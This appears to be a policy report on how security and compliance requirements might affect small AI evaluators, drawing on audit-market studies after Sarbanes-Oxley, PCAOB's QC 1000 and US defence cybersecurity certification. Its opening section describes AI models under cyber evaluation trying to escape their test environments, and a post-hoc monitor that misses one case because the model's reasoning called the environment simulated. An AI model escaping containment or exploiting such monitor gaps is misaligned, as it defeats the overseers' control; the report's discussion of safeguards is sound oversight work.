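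The organisations in these accidents were a frontier lab, a security company and a government institute, which undermines the assumption that a lab can avoid such accidents by working only with large or well-funded evaluators. This is not evidence that small evaluators are safer, since few of them run tests of this kind, and METR's stolen key shows that smaller organisations also make mistakes.

### The four practices Anthropic asked for

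Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents. It had resumed them by August 31, after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to four practices. Anthropic later described these practices as requirements for partners.

| Practice | What the evaluator does | How the cost behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Runs tests in a hardened environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and verifies this before each evaluation | Mostly fixed, plus a check each time |
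| Validation before a run | Has the model look for a way out under close supervision, and confirms that the task is solvable | Recurs with each evaluation |
| Explicit scope | States which targets, actions and networks are allowed | Close to zero |
| Real-time monitoring | Watches the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and ends any run that breaks the rules | Fixed for the system and staff, plus computing costs that grow with use |

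An evaluator can build an isolated environment once and use it for many tests, so isolation favours evaluators with a lot of work. Some tests need the internet, and for those Anthropic will work with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably stop a model that goes out of bounds.

Validation mostly takes staff time. Somebody has to watch the model try to escape, ideally inside a second sealed environment, and confirm that the exercise can be solved, because a model given an impossible exercise is more likely to look for a solution outside it. An evaluator that runs the same exercise a thousand times can validate it once, but a research group that keeps inventing new exercises has to validate each one.

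Evaluators can set the scope in a few sentences. Anthropic recommends instructions such as "You should not access the internet" over descriptions such as "You do not have internet access". If a description turns out to be false, as it did at Irregular, the model has no rule to follow.

Monitoring is probably the heaviest burden for a small group. Each run in the four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, too long for a person to watch during office hours. Software that stops runs automatically reduces the need for a night shift, but it has to detect problems reliably. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A separate set of monitors that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated and the monitor relied on that description.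 A small evaluator's own monitor could easily have the same weakness.

The lab could cover much of this cost. For its own tests, Anthropic has already built a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a human. If Anthropic lent partners that classifier and a sealed environment, a new evaluator would mainly need people who can design a good test. The practices apply in full only where partners use their own test environments, agents or supporting software, so an evaluator working on the lab's systems should avoid most of the expense.

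None of the four practices requires an outside auditor, a certificate or a security clearance. A skilled team could adopt them in less time than a Type 2 report takes, and they address the failures that occurred. They are therefore easier to justify than a general certification requirement, although monitoring and isolation could be too expensive for some groups. Anthropic intends to extend the guidance beyond evaluations and is writing similar practices for partners that use Mythos 5.

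Their effect on the number of evaluators is unknown, because Anthropic's announcement does not name the partners that agreed or mention any that declined. Irregular, at least, remained an evaluator. Anthropic wrote in July that it looked forward to working with Irregular again, and Irregular was among the outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Labs that keep working with a company after such an accident must value its skills highly. They might not keep working with a newcomer that had the same accident.

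Anthropic could answer part of the question by publishing lists of the outside cyber testers it worked with before July 23 and after August 31. The requirements changed between those dates and applied to every such partner, so the testers missing from the second list, and their reasons for leaving, would be more direct evidence than anything now public.

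## Statistical studies of audit markets after stricter regulation

Unlike AI evaluation, financial auditing has data from before and after stricter regulation. In 2002 the United States tightened its rules for firms that audit public companies, and researchers have since counted hundreds of small firms that left that market. Those exits do not explain why a few very large firms audit nearly all large companies, because that was already true before the rules took effect.

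### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

For nearly 25 years, American audit firms regulated themselves. They reviewed one another's work under a scheme run by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), whose criteria SOC 2 auditors use. After accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other large companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit regulator that answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for securities markets.

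*Audits of Public Companies* (2008), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, describes the new system. Firms that audit public companies register with the PCAOB and follow its standards. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and the rest at least once every three years. In 2003 it carried out limited inspections of only the largest firms, and in 2004 it began full inspections of firms of all sizes.

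The Act also bars audit firms from selling certain other services, such as bookkeeping and asset valuation, to the public companies they audit. The partners who lead and review an audit must hand it over after five consecutive years. From late 2004, auditors of all but the smallest public companies had to report on internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud in the accounts.

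Much of the cost of complying with stricter audit regulation is fixed, so it is a greater burden for a firm with two public clients than for one with eighty. Both need somebody to learn the standards, write procedures and prepare for inspections.

*Local and Regional Audit Firms and the Market for SEC Audits* (Read, Rama and Raghunandan, 2004) reports that auditors told Congress, the SEC and GAO that the regulatory changes would make many local and regional firms give up public clients. Auditors had an interest in lighter rules, so their forecast alone is weak evidence.

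### More than 600 exits

The forecast was right about the number of firms. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 SEC clients left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation* (Fargher, Jiang and Yu, 2018) dates these exits to 2002–2004.

A firm could leave this market without closing, by dropping the one or two public companies it audited and keeping its private clients and tax work. Similarly, an AI evaluator that stopped testing unreleased models could continue testing models already on sale.

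Official counts also fell, though by less. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) refers to more than 700 firms that audited public companies, besides the four largest. With the same exclusion, GAO counted 434 registered US firms with at least one public client for 2006. The two counts may not cover quite the same kinds of firm. If they do, the net loss was about 270, and several hundred newcomers must have replaced some of the firms that left. Under the square-root rule in Salop's model, fixed costs would have to rise 2.6-fold to cause a drop of that size, with everything else unchanged.

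A shortage of clients does not explain the exits. GAO's figures show how many companies of each size the four largest firms audited, and what share of all companies of that size this was:

| Client's yearly revenue | 2002 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 1,606 (44%) | 794 (22%) |
| $100 million to $500 million | 1,190 (90%) | 907 (71%) |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 498 (95%) | 516 (92%) |
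| Over $1 billion | 1,211 (98%) | 1,513 (98%) |

By these percentages, the smallest group had about 3,600 companies in both years. The four largest firms lost half of their clients in that group to other auditors. Across companies of all sizes, the other auditors' public clients rose from about 2,200 to about 3,300. If there were 700 of these auditors in the first year and 430 in the second, their average rose from about three clients each to between seven and eight.

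That calculation is rough, but it fits what a higher fixed cost should do, since there were fewer small firms and each had more clients to spread the cost over. It also implies that hundreds of small firms left the market while it was growing for firms their size. According to GAO, the market for auditing small public companies became much less concentrated over those four years because the largest firms were pulling back from it.

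### Whether the worse auditors left

DeFond and Lennox thought the exits were good for investors. The firms that left had more often avoided the AICPA's peer reviews or failed to comply with PCAOB rules, and the reviews and inspections they did undergo had found more serious problems. Their former clients were more likely to receive a going-concern opinion from the next auditor. This opinion is a formal warning that a company may not survive the coming year, and an auditor afraid of losing the client may hesitate to give it. DeFond and Lennox concluded that inspections improve auditing by giving weak auditors a reason to leave.

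Fargher and colleagues disagree. They found that the small auditors that left were no worse, on two other measures of quality, than the small firms that took over their clients. The first measure was discretionary accruals, the part of a company's reported profit that depends on managers' judgement and not on cash received or paid. The second was how likely the company was to correct its published accounts later.

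The two papers differ partly over what counts as a good audit. A firm that already plans to drop its public clients has little reason to register on time or prepare for a review, so DeFond and Lennox's compliance measure may reflect the decision to leave as well as the quality of the work. Their result on going-concern opinions avoids this problem, although a new auditor may be cautious because it does not know the client. Fargher and colleagues' measures are closer to what investors read, but a careless audit of honest accounts does not affect them. Neither paper gives a reason to doubt that many small firms left, but it is much less certain that those firms were worse than the ones that stayed.

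It is also unclear how much of the exit was due to cost, because inspections can drive a firm out by revealing poor work. Brian Daugherty of the University of Wisconsin told Compliance Week that negative inspection reports do the most harm to the smallest audit firms, typically those with a single public client. Their clients tend to move to other small firms without a published negative finding. A subsidy for compliance would not have saved a firm that lost its clients because of what an inspection revealed. But PCAOB inspectors did not reach small firms until 2004, so many of the firms that left by then must have acted on what they expected, either high compliance costs or a bad report.

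After Enron, auditors also had good reason to fear lawsuits, and several mid-sized firms told GAO in 2003 that litigation risk and insurance costs discouraged them from taking large public clients. The Act applied to all auditors of public companies at once, so there is no similar group of unaffected American firms to use as a comparison. Researchers can compare the firms that left with those that stayed, but they cannot easily tell how many would have left without the Act.

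The reasons for more recent exits are also unclear. Going Concern's *Fewer Auditors in the Game, Perfectly Fine Audits* says that Armanino and CLA, two well-known mid-sized firms, stopped auditing SEC companies in about 2023. The article suggests that they may have wanted to escape the PCAOB, but may also have been making room for private equity investors, whose ownership is hard to combine with an audit practice.

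### How eight large firms became four

Large companies have had few auditors to choose from for much longer. GAO traces how the "Big Eight" firms available to them in the 1980s became four. In 1989 Ernst & Whinney merged with Arthur Young, and Deloitte Haskins & Sells merged with Touche Ross. In 1998 Price Waterhouse merged with Coopers & Lybrand, which left five firms. One of the five, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors indicted it for obstruction of justice over its role as Enron's auditor. The remaining Big Four are Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC).

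Mergers therefore account for three of the four lost firms and a criminal case for the fourth. PCAOB inspections did not cause any of these losses, because they had not started. The Act also did not visibly increase concentration at the top of the market. The Big Four audited 98% of companies with revenues over $1 billion in both 2002 and 2006, and their share of all audit fees fell slightly, from 96% to 94%. Their HHI in 2006, calculated from fees across the whole market, was 2,300, well above the 1,800 threshold.

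Fixed costs contributed to the mergers. Former partners told GAO that their firms needed to pay for new computer systems, auditing methods and staff training, and that partnerships could not raise the money by selling shares. But these costs came from technology. The partners also wanted to follow their clients abroad and gain expertise they lacked. Ernst & Whinney, for example, was well established around the Pacific and specialised in healthcare, while its merger partner, Arthur Young, had no comparable network there but knew the technology industry.

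In 2002, KPMG, the smallest of the Big Four, had US revenues of $3.2 billion, while Grant Thornton, in fifth place, had $400 million. GAO simulated mergers among the smaller firms and found that the combined firms would still lack the resources to compete for large clients to any significant degree. Kitto (2019), in *The Effects of Non-Big 4 Mergers on Audit Efficiency*, studied actual mergers between small and mid-sized firms. When the merging firms worked in the same local markets, they needed fewer hours per audit without any loss of quality. The clients that switched to merged firms were also significantly larger. A merger can therefore give larger clients another auditor to consider, even though it reduces the number of firms.

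About 90% of large companies told GAO for its 2008 report that smaller audit firms lacked the capacity to audit them. Over 70% of the small and mid-sized audit firms GAO asked were not trying to win large clients. Among those that wanted to grow, the most common complaint was that they could not find qualified staff, and the second was that they were not well known. Some mentioned the burden of getting licences from many states, which resembles the problem of an evaluator facing incompatible requirements at several labs.

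One proposal was an accreditation scheme to help smaller audit firms make up for their lack of reputation, similar to what some people now propose for AI evaluators. Market participants doubted that it would help much. Accreditation may assure a large company that a small firm is competent, but the firm could still lack the two hundred auditors that a large audit might need.

### What clients would lose with a fifth firm gone

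In GAO's 2008 report, 82% of the largest companies said they had three or fewer auditors to choose from, and about 60% thought competition was inadequate. A company can have fewer than four real options because it cannot hire an audit firm that already does certain other work for it. Even so, GAO used a statistical model to attribute the recent rise in audit fees to factors other than concentration, and it recommended no action.

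Gerakos and Syverson's later study, *Competition in the Audit Market* (2013, revised 2015), estimates that if one of the Big Four disappeared, clients would lose $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion a year from having one fewer auditor to choose from. That equals 11% to 16% of the $11 billion public companies paid for audits in 2010. Weaker competition could add another $0.3 billion to $0.5 billion in fees. According to Chicago Booth's *What would happen if Big Four became Big Three*, policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic had been worrying that regulation or legal action could eliminate one of the four firms.

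The same method gives even larger costs for forcing companies to rotate auditors. Rotation every ten years would cost clients $2.4 billion to $3.6 billion a year, and rotation every four years would cost them $4.3 billion to $5.5 billion. Companies evidently see large differences between audit firms that look alike from outside. If labs see similar differences between evaluators, a rule that assigned evaluators by rotation would leave them worse off, even if every evaluator on the list was qualified.

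These are losses to the companies that choose and pay the auditors. The public's interest is different, because investors may benefit from an auditor whom managers dislike. A lab's loss when an evaluator leaves would be an even worse measure of the public's loss, since the lab might be glad to lose a harsh critic.

Weaker competition does not necessarily make audits worse, either. In a November 2025 paper in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, Ciconte and Kitto examined Big Four audits from 2008 to 2016, treating profits that stayed unusually high from year to year as a sign of weak competition. Going Concern reports that offices with such profits used fewer hours and produced better audits. Ciconte suggests that auditors build up skills that rivals cannot easily copy. The researchers are cautious about cause and effect, and they compared only Big Four offices with one another, so the result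 provides little evidence about what is lost when a small firm with unusual expertise leaves.

### QC 1000, a rule about the whole firm

The PCAOB's next large standard, QC 1000, takes effect on December 15, 2026. It covers a firm's quality control, the system it uses to make sure its audits are sound. Deloitte's *PCAOB Postpones Effective Date of Quality Control Standard* (2025) quotes the central requirement that all registered firms identify their specific risks and design policies and procedures to guard against them. Firms must also evaluate the system every year. QC 1000 is the audit rule most like SOC 2 or ISO 27001, because it concerns how an organisation runs itself and much of the work is a fixed cost.

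The PCAOB adopted QC 1000, its quality control standard for audit firms, in May 2024 and planned to apply it from December 2025, but firms objected strongly enough to get it delayed and softened. King & Spalding's *PCAOB Seeks to Postpone QC 1000* (2025) reports that the board added a year because some firms faced potentially "insurmountable" difficulties. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the QC 1000 Effective Date Extension*, a board member said that a more deliberative process would probably have made the delay unnecessary.

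In September 2026 the PCAOB adopted amendments that let firms choose the date of their yearly evaluation and keep their records for five years instead of seven. It also dropped a requirement for an outside expert to evaluate the quality control system. That requirement applied only to the largest auditors, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. The SEC approved the amendments on November 2 (Bramwell 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

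Small firms gain from the simpler paperwork, but the most visible concession went to the firms that could best afford to comply with the original rule. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* reports complaints from audit firms in general about the burden of implementation. A firm-wide system of documented controls is likely to be hardest for a one-partner practice, which has nobody to delegate the work to. The word "insurmountable" may have been an exaggeration, since firms that wanted a delay had good reason to use strong language. Few firms will have left the market because of a rule that is not yet in force, though some may have decided in 2024 that it was not worth waiting for.

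QC 1000 could provide better evidence than the 2002 Act did because it changes fewer things at once and no scandal on the scale of Enron coincides with it. If the number of registered firms with one to five public clients drops sharply in 2027 while larger firms stay, the fixed cost of a firm-wide control system would be a likely reason. The data would have to start before May 2024 to include firms that left early.

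### Small firms gain ground in Britain

How concentrated the UK audit market looks depends heavily on the measure used. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors there, reports that firms outside the Big Four did 40% of audits of "public interest entities" (mainly listed companies, banks and insurers) in 2024, up from 22% in 2020. In the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, their share rose from 6% to 13%.

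The Big Four's share is much larger by fees than by number of audits. They took 91% of the fees for all public interest entities and 98% of those for the FTSE 350, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Big Four Firms Keep Grip on Major Company Audits* (2025). If the four had equal shares and all the other firms were tiny, the HHI for public interest entities would be about 900 by number of audits, well below the threshold for high concentration, and about 2,070 by fees, which is above it.

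The smaller firms' gains are probably due more to the Big Four's decisions to give up clients than to easier entry. Bloomberg Law's *Big Four Firms Halve UK Clients Across 20 Years* (2026) reports that the Big Four gave up more than half of their listed British clients over two decades, while the total market value of the companies they audited more than doubled. BDO, the fifth-largest firm, became the second-largest auditor by number of clients. Large companies have not moved to smaller auditors. AB magazine's *Fingers in pies* notes that all 29 FTSE 350 companies that changed auditor in 2024 went to another Big Four firm. The government has shelved its plans for audit reform.

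The number of firms hardly changed. The FRC contacted 33 firms that audit public interest entities for *Key Facts and Trends in the Accountancy Profession 2026* (2026), compared with 34 a year earlier. That number doesn't show the rise of the smaller firms or the Big Four's dominance in fees. A count of AI evaluators has the same weakness, and there are no published fees to correct it.

### How far the comparison carries

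The law requires companies that sell shares to the public to be audited, a requirement GAO likens to a franchise for accountants. When a small auditor gave up its public clients after 2002, each of those companies had to hire another auditor, so the exits did not reduce the amount of auditing. Most AI evaluations are voluntary, so if a specialist in biological risk stops testing unreleased models, the lab may publish a shorter system card instead of replacing the specialist.

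The legal requirement also lets auditors pass on their costs. Audit fees rose significantly after the Act, and the people GAO interviewed attributed this partly to the extra work required under the new rules. METR cannot pass on its costs in this way because it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, so the same increase in cost could harm an evaluator like METR more than it harmed auditors.

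The number of customers also matters. More than 6,000 public companies needed an auditor in GAO's 2008 study, and over half were small. A local audit firm could survive on a few small clients without competing with KPMG. Frontier labs are few and rich, and their needs in a tester resemble those of the large companies, which chose auditors for capacity, expertise and reputation. The findings on large companies are therefore more relevant to the labs than those on small ones, and in those findings compliance costs are a minor obstacle.

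But size matters less to an AI evaluator than to an auditor. Auditing a multinational company takes hundreds of staff in many countries, whereas METR tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic with about 30 people. Because small teams can serve the evaluation market, it is more exposed to fixed compliance costs than the market for large audits, where small firms never seriously competed. In this respect, evaluators are more like the 600 small auditors than the Big Four or a company the size of Accenture.

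The benefits of strict rules apply less well to AI evaluators than the costs do. PCAOB inspectors examine the audits themselves, so it is at least plausible that inspections put more pressure on bad auditors than on good ones. A SOC 2 report does not cover the quality of an evaluator's tests. DeFond and Lennox's disputed finding that the auditors who left the market tended to be the worse ones therefore gives no reason to expect that evaluators who fail a security review write worse tests.

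The PCAOB also has to apply one set of standards to every audit firm and needs the SEC's approval to change them, so it cannot excuse a firm because a client likes it. A lab can waive a certificate for an evaluator it wants, or supply the secure laptops itself. That flexibility should make exits rarer among evaluators the labs already know, but it doesn't help groups the labs have never heard of. Unlike the PCAOB, a lab also doesn't have to publish its conditions in advance or invite comments on them.

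## Official cost estimates: cybersecurity certification and small firms

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is a US programme for checking that defence contractors protect sensitive information. It is closer to what labs might ask of evaluators than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which changed many rules at once, few of them about computer security. The defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, estimated what certification would cost firms of different sizes. Private assessors judge the contractors and must pass a security assessment themselves, which makes them a close counterpart to AI evaluators.

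A before-and-after comparison like the one for auditors isn't possible for CMMC, because in July the department suspended its plan to require outside assessments for many contractors from November 10, 2026.

### Three levels of certification

GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three levels. A contractor's level depends on the information it handles.

| Level | Information | Security requirements | Who does the assessment |
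|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or an outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | Critical controlled unclassified information | 134 | The government, every three years |

Controlled unclassified information is sensitive material that the government restricts but does not classify, such as technical drawings of a fighter jet's fuel pump. Level 2 with an outside assessor is the nearest equivalent to a lab's demand for a SOC 2 report. It is more rigid because all 110 requirements are set in advance, while an organisation seeking a SOC 2 report can choose many of its own controls.

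Under the rule in the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), contracting officers will not award a contract to a firm that lacks a passing assessment result at the required level, though senior officials can waive the assessment.

### What the official estimates leave out

The department estimated that a Level 1 self-assessment would cost nearly $6,000 for a small firm and about $4,000 for a larger one, DefenseScoop reported. The small firm may pay more because it is more likely to need outside help. An outside Level 2 assessment would cost nearly $105,000 for a small firm and about $118,000 for a larger one, according to an account of the proposed rule carried by Jivoo. The larger firm would pay only about 12% more, so by the department's figures the cost of outside certification depends little on firm size.

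Small firms spend most of this money on their own preparation, paperwork and staff time. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, a July 2026 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cost of a small firm's first Level 2 assessment at about $102,000, of which the assessor receives roughly $31,000. A donor who paid only an evaluator's audit invoice might therefore cover less than a third of the cost of certification.

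The estimates for Levels 1 and 2 also exclude the cost of the security controls themselves. Contractors had been required to have these controls for years, so the department reasoned that the costs "should already have been incurred and are not attributed to this rule." It counted the cost of the extra Level 3 controls because they were new.

Counting only the cost of the assessment is a reasonable way to measure the effect of a new rule, but it assumes that contractors already obeyed the old one. CSIS cites a 2022 inspector general's review of ten research contractors, all of which had broken the existing security standards. The official figure is even less suitable for an AI evaluator that has never had to meet those standards and would have to pay for the controls as well as the assessment.

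The US Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) estimates that the total cost for a small firm can reach about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment. If those figures are right, allowing firms to assess themselves would still leave about two-thirds of the cost. But these are upper estimates from an agency that represents small businesses, and the agency did not explain in its announcement how it calculated them.

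The Cyber AB, the non-profit that authorises CMMC's assessors, had to meet the Level 2 requirements too. In its response to the department's review, The Cyber AB (2026) listed its main expenses but blacked out the amounts. It had few technical staff, so it hired a company to run its security. It also paid for a practice assessment and for a government version of Microsoft's cloud, which it called "extremely expensive". Employees across the organisation wrote policies, inventories and diagrams. After the organisation passed, they had to review logs weekly and check quarterly who had access.

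The Cyber AB reduced the work by keeping controlled information in a separate part of its network. An AI evaluator could do the same with the systems that connect to unreleased models. METR's SOC 2 report, for example, covers only its evaluation platform.

There are few measured costs to check these estimates against. ExecutiveGov quotes $40,000 for one practice assessment at Level 2. SBA Office of Advocacy's *Department of War Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program Small Business Impacts* (2026), a notice for a meeting that March, asked small businesses how much certification had cost them. The office had already told the Department of War that the department's estimates were too low, but was still collecting the figures that could confirm this.

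### Small assessors with strict entry requirements

Outside assessors of CMMC contractors must pass a Level 2 assessment by a government team, and the government also checks their ownership. They must meet 12 requirements in all, according to *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks*, an analysis on the law firm Wiley's website.

The number of assessors has grown despite these conditions. GAO counted 92 authorised organisations in December 2025. Another 14 had passed the government's assessment but still lacked authorisation, and 14 more were waiting to be assessed. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported 103 authorised organisations in May, and The Cyber AB counted more than 110 in August. The number of individual certified assessors rose faster, from 633 in December to more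 than 1,100 in August.

According to The Cyber AB, about 80% of the assessor organisations are small businesses. Unlike some contractors, they cannot charge their security costs to the government, but The Cyber AB says they have largely met the requirements "without complaint". It concludes that small firms can afford the requirements.

That is the best evidence here that strict security conditions need not keep small organisations out. However, the Cyber AB has an interest in defending the programme, and it admits that some candidates failed but does not say how many. Assessors also sell expertise in the same standard they have to meet, so they may find it unusually easy to comply, and the experience helps them advise or judge clients. A biologist who tests AI models does not get that benefit from learning to write a network security plan.

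The planned rule was expected to bring assessors tens of thousands of customers, which made a large fixed cost worth paying. No comparable rule guarantees work to an AI evaluator that obtains a certificate.

Background checks appear to have slowed growth more than the cost of certification did. Every assessor must undergo a government investigation that takes several months, according to The Cyber AB, although most will see no controlled information during their work. Contractors' employees routinely handle such information without this investigation. The Cyber AB wants to replace the investigation with a commercial background check.

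It also wants to lower the minimum team from three certified assessors to two, which would allow 1,100 assessors to form up to 550 teams instead of about 366. Changing rules like these could expand an evaluation market without lowering the security standard for the organisations in it.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025) found a different weakness, in the enforcement of entry requirements. One of its ten recommendations was a quality check to ensure that each assessor met every requirement before authorisation.

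### Why the assessors were too few

A market can be short of evaluators without being concentrated. If 110 assessors had equal shares of the work, the HHI would be about 90, but they might still be too few to meet demand.

Poireault (2026), in *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*, reports that roughly 80,000 companies were expected to need outside certification. Certificates last three years, so 110 assessors would each have to complete about 240 assessments a year, or nearly one every working day. The SBA describes a larger gap, with more than 120,000 small businesses and about 100 assessors.

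But the department planned to add the requirement to contracts gradually, so those companies did not all need a certificate on the first day. According to the official estimates in BDO's *Defense Contractors Face a New Reality*, the programme would affect 1,104 small firms in its first year, 5,565 in its second, 18,554 in its third and 229,818 by its fourth. The step planned for November fell at the start of the second year. Even if all 5,565 small firms had needed outside assessments that year, each of the 110 assessors would have had only about one small client a week.

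In practice, demand for certification began before contracts required it. If assessment takes months, a firm that expects to bid cannot wait until a contract requires a certificate. CSIS also reports that large contractors increasingly demanded Level 2 compliance from subcontractors that did not need access to controlled information at the time, to protect themselves in case they shared such information later.

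An AI lab's purchasing department could do the same by asking every evaluator for a SOC 2 Type 2 report in case one later needed white-box access. Groups that only send prompts would then have to pay for a report too.

Defence executives already faced months-long waits for audits before the planned deadline, Lampert and Stone of Reuters reported in February 2026. In March, GAO criticised the department for having no documented plan in case private capacity fell short. The Cyber AB said in August that capacity was growing fast enough to meet demand by the end of 2028.

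### How the November deadline disappeared

The Department of War announced the suspension on July 13 in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). Self-assessment and the duty to protect government information remained in force. According to SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*, the department also suspended the two later phases, planned for 2027 and 2028.

Officials gave two main reasons. A memorandum described by Holland & Knight (2026) said the programme placed "significant and often prohibitive burdens" on contractors, especially small ones. Kirsten Davies, the Department of War's chief information officer, said there were too few assessors to do all the necessary evaluations by November (Department of War, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026).

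The shortage of assessors therefore helped to end the requirement for outside assessment, at least for a time. The European rules for AI labs carry a similar risk because they let a lab release a model without outside evaluation if the lab cannot find a qualified evaluator. In both cases, a small pool of evaluators can lead to less evaluation, not just higher prices and longer waits.

The suspension also hurt firms that had already invested. Eric Rockwell, who runs the assessor CMMC One, told Alspach (2026, *CMMC*) that building the business had required a "huge investment", which might not pay off if the government changed its approach. An AI evaluator that buys security to satisfy one lab faces a similar hold-up problem. The Cyber AB warned that its network of assessors and trainers would probably not survive another long delay without assurances about existing certificates and continued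 assessments.

The department set up a task force and asked for comments by August 14. In September Davies said it had received more than 1,100 responses and over 10,000 pages of documents (Harper, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, 2026). More than half of the respondents supported the pause and some reform. By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

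### Did small suppliers leave?

The department said that CMMC was forcing innovative companies out of defence work and cited the SBA as evidence. In its announcement, the SBA said that many firms had left or were considering leaving, but not how many were in each group. Combining the two groups makes the claim hard to assess, because a firm that is considering leaving may only be hoping for a better price or a change in the rules.

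Three aerospace companies told Reuters reporters Lampert and Stone that they each had a handful of suppliers that would not comply with the stricter requirements. Half of one company's suppliers had not said what they would do. The head of Pathfinder Manufacturing, a non-profit aerospace supplier, was unsure whether compliance was worth the cost because the supplier did little defence work and had strong demand from Boeing.

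Pathfinder's position fits the theory of fixed costs better than a general complaint about red tape would. A supplier with only a few defence contracts has little work to spread the cost over, and it has other work to turn to if it leaves. AI evaluators with good alternatives may respond similarly. For example, a security consultancy that tests one frontier model a year could return to its ordinary clients, and a university group could study models that anyone can download.

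Forecasts are much higher. Graham (2026), in *The real reason CMMC costs are shocking companies*, cites a projection that 15% to 20% of defence suppliers, or 33,000 to 44,000 companies, might leave the market. Graham works for Redspin, which sells CMMC services, and argues that the expense comes mainly from years of delayed compliance rather than from certification. The projection predates the suspension, so it does not show how many companies have left.

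The number of certificates also does not measure how many firms have exited. An adviser told Host in May that about 1% of 100,000 firms that were supposed to get Level 2 certification had done so. By August, The Cyber AB put the total at about 2,000. Most of the remaining firms still had time to apply when the department suspended the deadline, so they had not necessarily given up.

By contrast, MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that in a survey after the suspension, most respondents were continuing towards Level 2 certification or already had it, and spending on cybersecurity had largely stayed the same. But Redspin ran the survey, and firms that had already given up on defence contracts would have had little reason to answer.

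The evidence that firms left is therefore much weaker than in financial auditing. A better test would compare small firms that won contracts involving controlled information before and after the requirements began, and use similar firms without such contracts as a control group. The suspension makes this test harder, because firms that had planned to leave in November may have stayed.

### FedRAMP, SOC 2 and ISO 27001

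CMMC contractors often need their suppliers to hold certificates too. If they keep controlled information in a commercial cloud, the service must have approval from FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for assessing cloud security, or meet an equivalent standard. The Cyber AB complains that contractors must work out for themselves whether a supplier counts as a cloud provider and whether its FedRAMP status is valid.

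FedRAMP's reform, 20x, had not solved this problem by August 2026. The Cyber AB said the changing status of FedRAMP's older versions and 20x added to the confusion. This complaint concerns contractors that use cloud services, and it is not evidence about whether 20x has made approval faster or cheaper for cloud providers.

The Cyber AB suggests that the department accept ISO 27001 certification or a suitable SOC 2 Type 2 report for some cloud services, instead of requiring FedRAMP approval or its equivalent. It also wants cheaper CMMC assessments for firms that already hold an accredited security certificate. Both changes would reduce the cost of meeting overlapping requirements, a cost that AI evaluators working with several labs could also face. A Canadian supplier told Reuters that it would need to spend C$500,000, about US$365,000, to comply with American and European rules.

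The costs of SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates are harder to estimate. Accountancy firms' and certifiers' fees vary by client, and many of the price ranges online come from companies that sell compliance software or advice, which may quote low prices to attract customers or high ones to make their own product look cheap. The CMMC estimates are a better basis for an example, although a SOC 2 report will probably cost a small evaluator less than meeting all 110 Level 2 requirements.

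### The same bill for 10 people and for 200

Suppose evaluators spend $200,000 a year per employee, including salaries, computing and rent. An evaluator with 10 employees then has a yearly budget of $2 million, and one with 200 has a budget of $40 million. Suppose also that both pay the same amount for a certificate that lasts three years.

| Certification bill | 10 people | 200 people |
|---|---|---|
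| Department's estimate: $105,000 over three years | 1.75% of yearly budget | 0.09% |
| SBA's upper estimate: $593,800 over three years | 9.9% of yearly budget | 0.5% |
| SBA's upper estimate, all paid in the first year | 29.7% of that year's budget | 1.5% |

The small evaluator always pays 20 times as large a share of its budget because its budget is 20 times smaller. The important difference, between the rows, is whether an evaluator already has good security. One that does could probably afford 1.75% of its budget for an assessment, but one that has to build its security from nothing could need 10% for three years, the equivalent of one employee in ten.

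Assuming equal bills is a simplification, since a 200-person evaluator needs more laptops, software licences and training than a 10-person one. If the large evaluator paid five times the SBA's figure, its share would rise to about 2.5%, still a quarter of the small evaluator's. A small evaluator could save money by certifying only the few machines that handle a lab's secrets.

The timing of the expense may matter more than its size. CSIS points out that a company seeking its first defence contract may have to pay for new systems and an assessment before it can compete, while established contractors already have compliant networks. Some established firms can recover part of the cost through contracts that reimburse expenses, and others can include it in their bids. A new AI evaluator without a contract or grant could do neither.

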